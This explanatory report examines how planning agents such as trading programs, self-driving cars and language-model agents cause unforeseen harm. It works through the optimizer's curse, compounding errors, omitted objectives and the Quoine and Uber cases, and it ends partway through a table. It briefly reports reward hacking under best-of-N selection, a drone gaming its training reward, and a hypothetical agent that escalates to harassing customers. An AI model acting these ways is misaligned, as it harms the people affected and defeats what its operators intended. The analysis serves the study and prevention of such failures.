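# Emergent failures of AI planning agents in real operating data, and whether developers can foresee them

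## What is a planning agent, and what makes a failure emergent?

A planning agent is a system that chooses a sequence of actions toward a goal and carries them out. Some planning agents search explicitly through possible moves, and some follow trading rules that a programmer fixed in advance. Many recent ones are language models (AI systems that generate text) with access to tools such as a web browser or a command line. Planning agents buy and sell shares, drive cars and write software, mostly without a person approving each step. Occasionally one of them does serious harm that nobody designed and no broken part explains. This report is about whether the developer, the company that built the agent, could have foreseen that harm.

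### The planning loop

Ryan Calo's *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015) describes a robot as an artificial system that senses, processes and acts on the world. For a planning agent, it helps to split processing into predicting and choosing. The agent observes its situation by reading data, then predicts what various actions would lead to, using a world model, which is its internal picture of the situation. It compares the predicted results against its objective, the goal or score that its planning tries to achieve, and chooses the plan with the best predicted result. Then it acts, the situation changes, and the cycle repeats.

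In symbols, an agent with data *x* picks the plan *a* that maximises E[*U* | *x*, *a*]. Here *U* is the score that the objective assigns to an outcome, and E is the average over the outcomes that the world model predicts. The data, the world model and the objective therefore limit how good the plan can be, and planning can magnify a small error in any of them.

A self-driving car fits this description closely. It reads its cameras and other sensors, predicts where nearby people and vehicles will be over the next few seconds, compares possible paths for safety and progress, and steers. It repeats this many times a second.

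A trading program reads prices and the order book (the list of standing offers to buy and sell), chooses an order and sends it to the exchange. The simplest programs plan only in a minimal sense, but they follow the same loop, with the prediction implicit in a rule. For example, the rule "Buy when the price falls two per cent below its hourly average" relies on a forecast that the price will recover. The program reuses the programmer's original forecast every time it applies the rule.

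A language-model agent reads a request, some files and the output of its earlier commands. It generates text to work through possible next steps, issues a command, and receives the result as more text. Its world model and objective are harder to locate because they are mostly encoded in the numerical weights that training produced, supplemented by the user's request. A developer therefore cannot open a file and check what the agent is maximising.

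Only the car is a robot in the full physical sense. But Calo treats being a robot as a matter of degree, and his working test is whether a system changes its environment directly rather than just giving a person information. An agent that sends orders to an exchange or deletes files passes that test.

### Operating data and distribution shift

Operating data are everything the agent reads while running: sensor readings, prices, files, messages, passwords and other credentials, and the output of other agents. Developers choose, or at least collect, the training data they use to build the agent and the test data they use to check it before release. But operating data come from wherever the deployer (the person or company that puts the agent into use) uses it, and from anyone else who can write to a file or place an order there.

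Distribution shift is the statistical term for a mismatch between the cases an agent is tested on and the cases it meets in use. If an agent makes a mistake in one test case in a thousand, that figure estimates its error rate in use only if the same situations turn up about as often and mean the same thing. Either condition can fail. A car that learned to drive in a dry climate may meet snow, and a trading program may meet a price pattern that used to come before a recovery but now comes before a further fall.

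Planning agents are more exposed to this problem because their actions partly determine which situations they face. A plan that no earlier system tried can lead to data that none of them recorded.

### Emergent failures, bugs, breakdowns and attacks

An emergent failure is a harmful outcome that nobody designed and that arises when an agent's planning interacts with its operating data. Calo prefers "emergence" to "autonomy" for the underlying behaviour, because "autonomy" suggests that a machine has intentions. He says roboticists want emergence because it lets them set a goal and train a system toward it without writing code for every behaviour, and because it sometimes produces solutions that no person would have found. Gillette, for example, reportedly got a patentable toothbrush improvement by feeding parameters into an algorithm called a "Creativity Machine". Developers cannot simply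 remove the freedom that allows harmful surprises, because it also allows useful results like this one.

In a pure case of emergent failure, the code does what the programmer meant it to do, every part works, and nobody intends harm. This distinguishes it from a plain bug, such as code that subtracts a number it should add, from a component breakdown, such as a sensor that stops working, and from a deliberate attack.

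Pure cases are rare, and the categories overlap. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (Scott and Yampolskiy, 2019) reproduces an older list of computer risks that has separate entries for program bugs, equipment malfunction, wilful misuse, and omissions in the requirements (the statement of what a system has to do). Most emergent failures would also fit under the last entry, since with hindsight somebody can nearly always name a requirement that the developers left out. Whether to call that omission a bug is largely a matter of taste.

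Attacks are also hard to separate from accidents. Scott and Yampolskiy label the "flash crash" of May 2010, in which a leading index of US share prices briefly fell by about 9%, as both accidental and malicious. They say trading programs were badly prepared for large volumes of trades that somebody had placed strategically.

Scott and Yampolskiy's labels also depend on foreseeability. They call an unforeseen failure accidental if nobody reasonably could have foreseen it, and negligent if somebody could have. They do not mean these words in the legal sense. Sorting a case therefore requires first deciding what the developer could have foreseen, and they concede that their own sorting is partly subjective.

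### Weak emergence and the limits of prediction

Philosophers have a stricter notion of emergence, which bears directly on prediction. In *Weak Emergence*, Mark Bedau (1997) considers a system of many small parts, with a rule for how the parts change from one moment to the next. A large-scale feature of the system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rule and the external conditions, but only by simulation, which means applying the rule repeatedly and seeing what happens. External conditions include the starting state and anything that enters from outside.

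In most textbook science, we can calculate a result without working through every step that leads to it. If every bacterium in a dish divides once per generation and none dies, a single bacterium has 2ⁿ descendants after *n* generations, so we can calculate the hundredth generation directly. In a later paper, *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, Bedau calls this kind of calculation a "short-cut" derivation, which is not possible for weakly emergent features.

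Bedau's main example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, played on a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive at the previous step. A living cell dies if fewer than two or more than three were. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether a five-cell pattern called the R pentomino will grow forever is to run it. The pattern changes irregularly and throws off smaller patterns, then settles down after 1,103 steps in an area of 51 by 109 cells.

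For a planning agent, the rule is roughly the agent's software, and the external conditions are roughly its operating data. The developer has the software but, even with unlimited computing power, would not have next month's files, prices and passwords. Bedau notes that predicting an open system, such as this agent, would require knowing in advance every detail of what will enter it from outside. Nobody has that knowledge, so such systems are predictable only "in principle".

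Developers still have some hope of foreseeing emergent failures, because Bedau shows that simulation can reveal how often a pattern occurs. In the Game of Life, a "glider" is a small pattern that travels across the grid, and in general nobody can tell by inspection whether a given random grid will soon produce one. Running many random grids shows what proportion do, and that proportion can serve as a probabilistic law. Developers can similarly estimate how often an agent fails by running it through thousands of simulated tasks. However, the law for gliders holds for grids drawn in the same random way, and simulated tasks are not a random draw from real ones. Because of this distribution shift, the failure rate in simulation may not match the rate in real use.

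The other reason comes from a critic, Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), who argues in *Setting the Demons Loose* that the lack of a short cut rules out only the most precise predictions, whereas scientists and engineers need predictions with varying degrees of precision. He draws partly on the halting problem, the proof that no single procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. The proof still allows many procedures that each give the right answer for a broad class of cases. The argument seems right, and it matters more to developers than the original thesis does, because a developer can know that an agent might do something dangerous around 3 a.m. on a given night without knowing its exact state at that time.

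Bedau's definition of weak emergence concerns which derivations of an outcome exist, whether or not anybody has thought of them, so surprise alone does not make an outcome weakly emergent. Many failures that people call emergent would probably not meet the definition, because somebody could have predicted the harm beforehand with a short piece of reasoning.

### Calo's hybrid car

*Is the law ready for driverless cars?* (Calo, 2018) describes a hypothetical case of this kind, in which driverless cars are common and safer than human drivers. One manufacturer sells a driverless hybrid, with a petrol engine and an electric motor, that learns to reduce its environmental impact. The designers make fuel efficiency its objective and let it experiment with how it runs its systems, as long as it follows the rules of the road and meets its passengers' expectations.

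About a month after release, one of these cars calculates that it performs better overall if it starts the day with a full battery, so it runs its petrol engine overnight in the garage. Carbon monoxide from the exhaust kills everyone in the household. In court, the designers say they had considered crashes and a car running out of fuel and stranding somebody, but never poisoning. Calo thinks this could be a real defence, since even liability without fault normally requires the category of harm to be foreseeable.

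The objective is fuel efficiency, and it contains no term for anybody's safety. The two limits on the car's experiments do not fill the gap. Rules of the road govern driving, and this car is parked. Passengers have expectations about their journeys, and at night there are no passengers, only people asleep in a house. (Calo does not give the arithmetic behind the plan. Idling an engine to charge a battery usually wastes fuel, so the plan might win only under a flawed score, for instance one that counted fuel burned on the road and ignored fuel burned in the garage.)

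Calo does not list the car's data either, but the plan needs little more than the battery level, fuel use and a record of past trips. The car has no carbon monoxide reading, no sign that it is in an enclosed space, and no information about who is on the other side of the wall. Fixing only the objective or only the data would not have helped, because the car needs a gas sensor to detect the danger and a penalty for poisoning people to make the sensor's reading affect its score.

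The danger was well documented long before Calo wrote. In 2005 the US road safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), rejected a petition to require carbon monoxide detectors in new petrol vehicles. The detectors would have shut off a stationary car's engine when carbon monoxide inside the car passed a set level. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (2005), the notice that explains the refusal, gives an average of 222 accidental deaths a year from carbon monoxide in stationary vehicles between 1995 and 1997. The agency also reviewed death certificates from 35 states for 1998 and found 140 deaths from vehicle exhaust, 92% of them in a garage, home or residence. In one typical scenario, somebody left a car running in an attached garage and a person indoors died. In 71% of the deaths the victim was outside the vehicle, which was the agency's main reason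 for thinking a detector inside it would do little good.

Keyless cars then added a new way for this to happen, because drivers could walk off with the key fob while the engine was running. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Theft Protection and Rollaway Prevention* (2011) proposed audible warnings, partly to prevent poisoning from cars left running in garages attached to homes. In May 2018, the month of Calo's column, Fortune (2018) reported that the New York Times had counted 28 such deaths since 2006. Hybrids are a particular problem, according to Digital Trends, because a driver may think the car is off when the engine has stopped but the ignition is still on.

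### Category, mechanism and instance

Given this record, the designers' claim that they could not have foreseen the deaths is only partly right. Somebody can foresee a failure at three levels.

The category is the kind of harm, which in this case is carbon monoxide poisoning from a car running in an attached garage. NHTSA had published statistics on these poisonings, so a car designer could have foreseen them and probably should have.

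The mechanism is how the harm comes about. By 2011 NHTSA had foreseen one mechanism, in which a driver forgets to switch off a keyless car. In Calo's story, a learning system instead finds that having a full battery in the morning improves its score, so it starts the engine to charge the battery. Accident statistics could not have shown this mechanism, because no car had done it. A designer could have imagined it, as Calo did, but would have had to look for it.

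The instance is the particular event, involving this car and this family on this night. Nobody could have foreseen it, and the same is true of almost every accident, including ordinary car crashes.

Much disagreement about foreseeability comes from people answering at different levels. Even within one level, the answer can depend on how broadly the category of harm is described. Calo presents his case as an unforeseeable category of harm, which is plausible if the category is "deaths caused by a car's own energy-saving strategy" but very hard to defend if it is "deaths from exhaust in a garage".

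How a failure is described has practical consequences. NHTSA's *Bipartisan Infrastructure Law*, a summary of the agency's tasks under that statute, includes a rule requiring keyless cars with combustion engines to shut off automatically after idling for some time. Legislators had forgetful drivers in mind, but a shut-off that the car's own software could not override would probably have saved the family in Calo's story too, because it stops the engine whatever the reason it was running. A designer who had foreseen only the category of failure could have installed one, because the category is fairly narrow. If the designer had foreseen merely that an adaptive car "might hurt somebody", they would not have known what device to install.

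## How can competent planning on real data lead to harm?

To foresee how a failure will happen, and not only its category, a designer needs some idea of which mechanisms to look for. Four general mechanisms can turn competent planning into harm. A planner tends to pick options whose value it has overestimated. Small errors build up over many steps. An objective can leave out something people care about. Parts that each work as specified can combine in a way nobody checked.

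### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a trading program compares ten possible trades, all of which are truly worth zero. Its estimates are right on average, but each has a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit. The program picks the trade with the highest estimate. On average, that estimate is about 1.5 units, even though the trade is worth zero. With 100 such trades, the highest estimate averages about 2.5 units, and with 1,000 it averages about 3.2.

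The estimate for any given trade is as likely to be too low as too high, but the highest estimate among many trades tends to be too high. A high estimate can come from real value or from overestimation, and a program that picks the maximum selects for both. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006.

The curse weakens when the options really differ. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for a choice among three options. If all three are equally good, the chosen one falls short of its estimate by 0.85 standard deviations on average. If their true values lie one standard deviation apart, the planner picks the best option 73% of the time and the average shortfall is 0.54. The original paper reported 0.22 for that last figure because of a simulation error, so the curse weakens more slowly than that paper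 suggested.

Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, prove a general version for a self-driving system. Their planner replans ten times a second, and in each of two rounds it scores 135 candidate manoeuvres with a world model. Write *V*(*a*) for the true value of plan *a*, and *e*(*a*) for the model's error, so that the estimate is *V*(*a*) + *e*(*a*). Let *c* be the plan the planner chooses and *b* the plan that is truly best. Since *c* has the highest estimate, *V*(*c*) + *e*(*c*) is at least *V*(*b*) + *e*(*b*), which rearranges to

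*V*(*b*) − *V*(*c*) ≤ *e*(*c*) − *e*(*b*).

The left side is the value the planner loses by not choosing the best plan, which cannot be negative. If the model is right on average about every fixed plan, *e*(*b*) averages zero, so the average overestimate of the chosen plan is at least as large as the average loss.

An overestimate does not by itself cause harm. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a statistician who published on the same effect in 2007, stresses that the optimizer need not be making bad decisions, even though the naive estimate of how well things will go is too optimistic. In the trading example, a wider search does no harm because every trade is worth the same.

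An inflated estimate can cause harm when the program uses it to decide whether to act at all. In a modified version of the example, each trade really loses one unit, and the program can also do nothing, which is worth exactly zero. With one candidate trade, random error makes it look profitable about 16% of the time. With ten candidates, at least one looks profitable about 82% of the time, and with 100 this is almost certain. Considering 100 candidates instead of one raises the average loss from 0.16 units to nearly 1, even though each estimate is just as accurate.

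Wider search can also backfire when the estimates of bad options are noisier than those of good ones. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, analyse "best-of-N" selection, in which a system generates N candidates, scores them automatically and keeps the top scorer. They find that the result depends on the pattern of scoring errors:

- If errors follow a bell curve with the same spread for every candidate, more candidates keep helping.
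- If errors follow a Laplace distribution, which has somewhat more large errors, the benefit levels off.
- If huge errors are common enough, a very high score eventually carries no information, and the chosen candidate is no better than average.
- If the spread is largest for the worst candidates, the choice can end up worse than a random pick.

Wide search rarely caused such failures in the real language model answers that Gui and colleagues examined, and all of the failures occurred in code generation.

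A planning agent's estimates are probably noisiest for unfamiliar plans. A driving model trained on competent drivers has few examples of cars braking late or pulling out early, so it predicts the results badly. If it happens to predict that braking late works well, the planner will brake late. Qu and colleagues make the same argument, and they note that the data needed to correct such errors would come largely from crashes and near-crashes, which nobody can gather on public roads.

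Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, tested this with a simulated robot arm. A model proposed up to 75 short movements at a time, and a checker predicted the result of each and picked the best. The researchers added errors only to the checker. With random errors of about 10 centimetres in predicted object positions, the robot completed one task, handing over a soda, in five of ten runs with five candidates and in one of ten with 75.

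They chose that task because the effect was strong. Ten runs is also a small sample. Across all 60 test cases and three kinds of checker error, increasing the number of candidates from one to 75 raised safe completion slightly, from 43.8% to 47.0%. An accurate checker raised it to 49.8%.

I think their result on safety filters matters more than either figure. They discarded every movement that the checker predicted to be unsafe, then counted how often the best remaining movement was unsafe. The count rose from 95 decisions with five candidates to 161 with 75 candidates. No filter that relies on the checker's predictions can remove these cases, because the checker wrongly predicted that the movements were safe.

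Language-model agents face the curse too. *Belief-Calibrated Optimization* (2026) describes an agent that repeatedly edits a program or a prompt, tests each version and keeps the one that scores highest. Part of that score is luck on those particular tests, so the version may do worse on new tasks.

### When corrections help

The usual remedy, which Smith and Winkler also recommended, is a Bayesian correction. The planner starts from the average value of similar plans and moves further toward a new estimate the more reliable that estimate is. Suppose similar plans are worth 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. Plan A has an estimate of 3 with a standard error of 2, and plan B has an estimate of 2 with a standard error of 0.5. The correction shrinks A's estimate to 0.6 and B's to 1.6, so the planner switches to B.

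If all the estimates are equally noisy, the correction shrinks them by the same proportion and their ranking doesn't change. But the correction can still stop the planner from acting. In the example where every trade loses a unit, a program with accurate data on how such trades usually turn out would make none.

But making the correction requires knowing how good such plans usually are and how noisy the estimates are. A developer can measure both on test data. Under distribution shift, when the correction is most needed, both figures can be wrong, which makes the correction least reliable.

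A cruder option is to lower the score of any unfamiliar plan. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), ordinary best-of-N selection improved and then got worse as the number of candidates grew, while selection with such a penalty kept improving. However, a heavy penalty also rejects good plans that are unusual. Khattar and colleagues tried choosing at random among the high-scoring plans instead of always taking the top one. With 75 candidates, this raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% when the checker simulated an arm that responded too weakly, but no single setting worked best for every kind of error.

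### Errors that compound over steps

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will still fail most 100-step tasks if any mistake ruins the task. Its chance of success is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, compared with about 0.90 for a ten-step task.

This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that the agent never repairs one. An agent that checks its work can do better than this, but agents can also do worse if one mistake makes others more likely.

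In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how badly mistakes can compound in imitation learning, in which a system learns to copy an expert. For example, a car might learn from recordings of a good driver who stays in the middle of the lane. Those recordings contain no examples of steering back from the kerb, so if the car drifts toward the kerb, it may keep making mistakes until the trip ends.

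Let *ε* be the car's error rate per step on situations the expert meets, *T* the number of steps, and 1 the largest possible loss on any step. In the worst case, the car never recovers from its first mistake. A first mistake at step *t* has a probability of at most about *ε* and spoils the remaining *T* − *t* + 1 steps. Summing over all steps gives *εT*(*T* + 1)/2, which grows with the square of *T*. Ross and Bagnell state the bound as *εT*². For 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, the sum is about 50 spoiled steps, compared with one if every mistake affected only its own step.

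The bound is an upper limit based on pessimistic assumptions. Many mistakes are easy to recover from, and the total error then grows roughly in proportion to the length of the task. Developers can also improve recovery by letting the learner take control and having the expert say what to do in the situations the learner gets into, a method that Qu and colleagues build on. The bound does show that an error rate measured in the expert's situations may be a poor guide to performance on a long task.

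Planners that look ahead with a world model have a similar problem. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks one way of acting above another when the true order is the reverse. The paper proves that practically every imperfect model is exploitable if the agent has a rich enough range of ways to act. This result alone is not very alarming, because a reversal between two almost equally good plans does little harm.

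The paper therefore also gives a limit on how large the reversals can be. Let *δ* be the most by which the model can misjudge the probability of any event at the next step, let *H* be roughly the number of steps the planner looks ahead, and let each step earn a reward between 0 and 1. The model cannot rate one plan better than another by more than about *δH*² if the other plan is actually better by more than that amount. With *δ* at 0.001, this limit is 0.1 for a planner looking ten steps ahead and 10 for one looking 100 steps ahead. Planning ten times as far ahead therefore makes the limit 100 times larger, though the actual reversals may be much smaller.

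Planning with a bad enough world model can be worse than not planning. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) compares planners on a small simulated software project that awards points for features shipped and subtracts them for bugs and untidy code. A simple rule with no world model scored 5.0. A planner that looked three steps ahead with an accurate model scored 7.5, and one that looked two steps ahead with a language model's predictions scored 0.0. Some of that failure may have come from language model replies that the program could not read and treated as predictions that nothing would change.

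### An objective that omits what matters

Better predictions would not help an agent whose objective is wrong. *Remedies for Robots* (Lemley and Casey, 2019) describes engineers training a drone to stay inside a circle and fly toward its centre. The drone improved for a while, but then began turning away from the centre and flying out of the circle whenever it came near the edge.

The engineers eventually found that their own routine was the cause. Each time the drone left the circle, they switched it off, carried it back inside and started again. In the drone's data, it therefore ended up closer to the centre after leaving the circle, and its learning algorithm learned this pattern.

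Some made-up numbers illustrate why this plan could score better than flying back. Suppose the drone loses one point for every second it spends away from the centre. From near the edge, flying back takes eight seconds, so the drone loses eight points. Flying out takes one second, after which somebody switches the drone off, and it restarts inside the circle having lost one point. It loses no points during the minutes that a person spends walking across the field, because it is off and records nothing.

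The prediction in this story was correct, because leaving was a quick way back to the centre as long as the engineers kept up their routine. The objective was at fault. It rewarded only being near the centre, while the engineers also wanted the drone to fly there. They could have fixed it by adding a large penalty for crossing the edge.

The story is an anecdote that Lemley and Casey heard in a conference presentation in 2014. They knew of no earlier account in print, so nobody can check the drone's reward or its training data. It is still a useful illustration because it separates the levels of foreseeability. The engineers could have foreseen that a learning system might collect its reward in some unintended way. To foresee this particular way, they would have had to see carrying the drone as part of its environment, and they presumably thought of it as a pause between tests.

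Lemley and Casey's medical example has the same structure. In the 1990s, researchers trained a system on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were at risk. It learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. That was true in the records because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where they got more aggressive treatment. The system only predicted risk, but a planner that used its predictions to decide whom to admit would have sent home asthma patients, whose lower death rate depended on that treatment. The model was simple enough to read, so the researchers caught the error before it hurt anyone.

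With language-model agents, the omission is often in an ordinary instruction. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) imagine a company that tells an agent to reduce cancellations. The agent finds that guilt-inducing messages work well, and it escalates until it is harassing customers. The instruction was reasonable, and a human employee would have understood most of what it left out.

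Omitting a value from the score also makes the optimizer's curse more dangerous. If the score doesn't penalize harassment, a wider search is more likely to find a plan that uses it, even when the agent's predictions are perfect.

### Accidents in which every part works

A company has one program that deletes any file that hasn't been opened for 90 days, and an old indexing program that opens every file once a week. The company tells a new agent to cut computing costs. The agent finds that nobody uses the index and switches the indexing program off. Ninety days later, the first program deletes the company's tax records, which only the indexing program had been opening.

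In this invented example, each program did what its specification required. The tax records had survived only because of a side effect that no specification mentioned, and nobody was responsible for keeping them.

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the classic account of such events in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that combine two properties. The first is interactive complexity, where parts affect one another in ways that operators neither expect nor see. The second is tight coupling, where one event leads quickly to the next and leaves little chance to intervene. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, though they can still be rare.

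A system with 20 parts has 190 pairs of parts and 1,140 groups of three, so a developer who has tested every part thoroughly may have tested very few of the combinations. Lemley and Casey, citing work by Marc Canellas and colleagues, write that more complex systems may fail less often overall but be more likely to fail severely.

Perrow's accidents typically begin with several small faults that interact. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that accidents can also happen without any faulty component. She treats safety as a problem of control. Each controller, whether a person or a program, has a model of the process it controls. Accidents happen when that model stops matching the process or when no controller enforces a necessary limit.

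One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The most likely explanation is that the landing legs sent a brief signal as they unfolded, which was normal for those legs. The software read the signal as touchdown and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. Engineers examining the legs and the software separately could have passed both.

A company can use the word "normal" to excuse an accident as bad luck, on the grounds that complex systems are bound to have them. Perrow did not intend this. He thought society should abandon nuclear power because its accidents were both inevitable and catastrophic. Developers also choose how complex and tightly coupled a system is. In the tax records example, the company could have loosened the coupling by keeping deleted files recoverable for a month, without foreseeing anything about an indexing program.

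Leveson's approach leaves less room for the excuse, because analysts using it must ask which limit was missing and who should have enforced it. A hazard analysis method based on the approach is meant to find such gaps before a system runs. However, a missing limit, like an omitted requirement, is easy to name in hindsight, so naming one after a failure is poor evidence that an analyst would have found it beforehand.

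### How recent classifications sort agent failures

Two papers from 2026 classify the failures of language-model agents by source, but neither matches these four mechanisms well. *AgentDoG*, from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, labels each case by where the risk came from, how the agent misbehaved and what harm resulted. It groups the sources of risk into user input, the agent's observations of its environment, outside tools and the agent's internal logic. These groups contain eight kinds of source, six of which mainly concern malice or tampering, such as instructions an attacker has hidden in a web page. The other two, unreliable information and the agent's own internal failures, cover cases where nobody means harm.

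Most of the four mechanisms therefore fall under internal failures. An omitted objective fits best, because one of the paper's types of misbehaviour is flawed planning, which includes failing to anticipate "foreseeable negative consequences". Applying that label, like applying Scott and Yampolskiy's, requires first deciding what was foreseeable. The optimizer's curse and compounding error have no entries of their own. *AgentDoG* does judge an agent's whole sequence of steps, where compounding would show, and not just its final answer. It also observes that risks often emerge from the interaction of inputs, reasoning, tools and actions, but its eight kinds of risk source do not include interactions.

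Chocron and colleagues, who want to trace harmful agents back to their owners, name three sources of unintentional harm. The agent may misread its goal or pursue it too hard, the operator may specify or configure the task badly, or content in the environment may redirect the agent. The first two thoroughly cover omitted objectives and partly cover the optimizer's curse. None covers errors that accumulate, or programs that each work correctly but cause harm together.

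These gaps make sense given what the classifications are for. Having one place to look helps a monitor flag unsafe behaviour or an investigator find an account holder. But it could mislead a developer trying to prevent the next failure. Filing the lost tax records under "internal failure", for example, would lead the developer to retrain an agent that had done exactly what the company asked.

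## What happens when the data are missing or misread?

When a piece of its data is missing, a planning agent usually carries on with a substitute, such as a default number a programmer chose long before, a guess based on what an object looks like, or a summary of a conversation that grew too long to keep. Each substitute can be sensible on its own and still lead to a terrible plan. In each of the four cases below, someone involved had anticipated at least the general danger.

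### A fallback price for an empty order book

Quoine, a Singapore company, ran an exchange for cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin and ether. It also traded there as a market maker, a firm that constantly offers both to buy and to sell so that other customers can find someone to trade with. Quoine's chief technical officer estimated that it did about 98% of the exchange's market making, according to the Singapore Court of Appeal's judgment in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). A quoting program based Quoine's offers on prices from other exchanges.

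On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed the passwords of several critical systems but forgot to make the matching changes to the quoting program. The program could no longer fetch outside prices, so it stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin. It sent no error message because somebody had disabled that setting. Over the next six days, customers used up the remaining orders.

Two customers, a firm called Pulsar and a Mr Tomita, had borrowed ether from Quoine to speculate with. The exchange's software continually calculated what it would cost them to buy back the ether they owed, using the offers then in the order book. Suppose a trader owes 100 ether. If at least 100 are on offer at 0.04 bitcoin each, buying them back costs 4 bitcoin. If only 50 are on offer at that price and the next 50 are offered at 10 bitcoin each, it costs 502 bitcoin. The trader now looks bankrupt, even though the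 debt and the price of ether elsewhere have not changed.

On the night of 19 April the software calculated that both customers were close to being unable to repay, and it bought ether on their behalf to close their loans. It used market orders, which accept the best price available, however bad. Pulsar's orders took the cheapest offers first and then increasingly expensive ones, while other customers' trading programs raised their prices as the order book thinned.

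Eventually the cheapest ether left belonged to B2C2, an English trading firm. B2C2's program normally read the 20 best orders in the book, ignored very small ones and calculated a starting price, which further rules then adjusted. If the book was empty, the program would have no starting price and would fail. Maxime Boonen, the director who wrote almost all of it, therefore gave it a "deep price" to fall back on. For selling ether he first chose a very high number, then 50 bitcoin, and finally 10. The fallback kept the program running without supervision. It was also meant to protect B2C2 if somebody accepted the offer, which would probably happen only in a very strange market.

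The going rate was about 0.04 bitcoin per ether. In 13 trades, B2C2's program sold about 309 ether at about 10 bitcoin each, roughly 250 times that rate. It received about 3,093 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. The exchange sold some 3,000 bitcoin on behalf of Pulsar, which had about 13.5. The exchange had no check on whether a customer could pay, so it debited the full amounts and left both buyers' accounts with negative balances.

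### Whose knowledge counts when two programs trade

Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. Its user agreement said that filled orders were irreversible, so B2C2 sued for breach of contract. B2C2 won at trial and, by four judges to one, on appeal. Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake, a doctrine under which a contract is void if one side is mistaken about a term and the other side knows it. Singapore courts can also set a contract aside if the other side merely ought to have known about the mistake and behaved unconscionably. Both versions depend on what B2C2 knew, but nobody at B2C2 knew that the trades were taking place.

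The majority looked to what Boonen knew because his program was deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output. Such a program can do only what its programmer has set it to do. The judges could therefore trace the offer at 10 bitcoin back to Boonen and ask why he had programmed it.

The majority considered what Boonen knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades, but not what he realised afterwards. A programmer's intentions are most definite at the time of writing, but the majority included the later period because somebody might learn that other people were trading by mistake and leave the program running to profit from it.

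Legal commentators had objected that a programmer cannot know about a mistake that has not yet happened. The Singapore Court of Appeal agreed that programmers are "not expected to be prophets", but held that knowledge of a type of mistake is enough. It asked whether Boonen knew, or ought to have known, that only a mistaken buyer would accept the deep price, and whether he meant to take advantage of that. The trial judge had found that he did not. Boonen knew the order book might empty, but he thought it unlikely that anyone would accept the offer and had not considered in detail how that might happen.

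The majority's conclusion doesn't fit this test well. The majority said Boonen would have had to foresee "a perfect storm of events", from the quoting program's problems to the trades, which is the whole mechanism, whereas the test concerns only a type of mistake. Boonen could have known that anybody paying 250 times the going rate was probably mistaken without knowing anything about passwords. On these facts the difference may not matter, because the test requires more than knowing that a mistake is probable, and he had set the price partly with extraordinary market conditions in mind.

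Lord Mance, who dissented, would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. Boonen himself thought something had broken, and at 6.15 the next morning he emailed Quoine under the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance argued that people who trade by computer do not thereby accept the risk of every obvious malfunction, and that it was unconscionable to keep a windfall after recognising it at once as the result of an error. The majority thought it artificial to imagine people reviewing the terms, because the traders had chosen a system in which nobody did so and had not bargained for a right to check.

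Mance has the better argument about who should keep the money, since the error was obvious and B2C2 did not claim that returning the bitcoin would harm it. But his test doesn't help much to decide what a developer could have foreseen, because it involves judging the trades with information that nobody had when Boonen wrote the program. Deciding that requires something like the majority's question, which is harder to apply to an agent that learns its behaviour from data. No programmer chose what such an agent would do with a given input, so tracing its output back may not lead to a decision that anyone made. The trial judge expected the law to develop further for a program that could be "said to have a mind of its own".

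Both companies had foreseen the category of failure. Boonen had planned for an empty order book. Four weeks before the trades, Quoine had posted a warning that its system might produce an "aberrant value" for a price and that it might cancel the resulting trades. (The courts held that this warning was not part of the contract, because Quoine had not given its users enough notice of it.)

Neither company seems to have foreseen the mechanism. Boonen had never considered how the exchange treated customers who traded with borrowed money. Quoine was better placed to work it out, because it controlled the passwords, the quoting program, the loan calculation and the forced purchases. Most of the loss could have been prevented without foreseeing this particular failure. If the exchange had refused to spend bitcoin that a customer did not have, Pulsar could have lost about 13.5 bitcoin instead of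 3,000, regardless of what had emptied the order book.

### A pedestrian with no tracked path

Unlike Quoine's program, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, did receive the data it needed. On the night of 18 March 2018, its sensors detected a pedestrian in plenty of time, but its software then discarded the record of how she had been moving. She was 49 and was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo with an operator in the driver's seat, hit and killed her at 39 miles an hour.

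*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), an accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), explains how the driving software predicted where objects would go. The software first labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and a goal typical of that label. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane was normally assigned the goal of continuing along the lane.

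Two design choices turned out to matter a great deal. Whenever an object's label changed, the software ignored its earlier positions and started again. And pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no goal at all. The software could still predict that such a person would cross, but only from their measured speed and direction, and only if it kept labelling them as a pedestrian. It never gave this woman that label. The car's own records show what it did instead:

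| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
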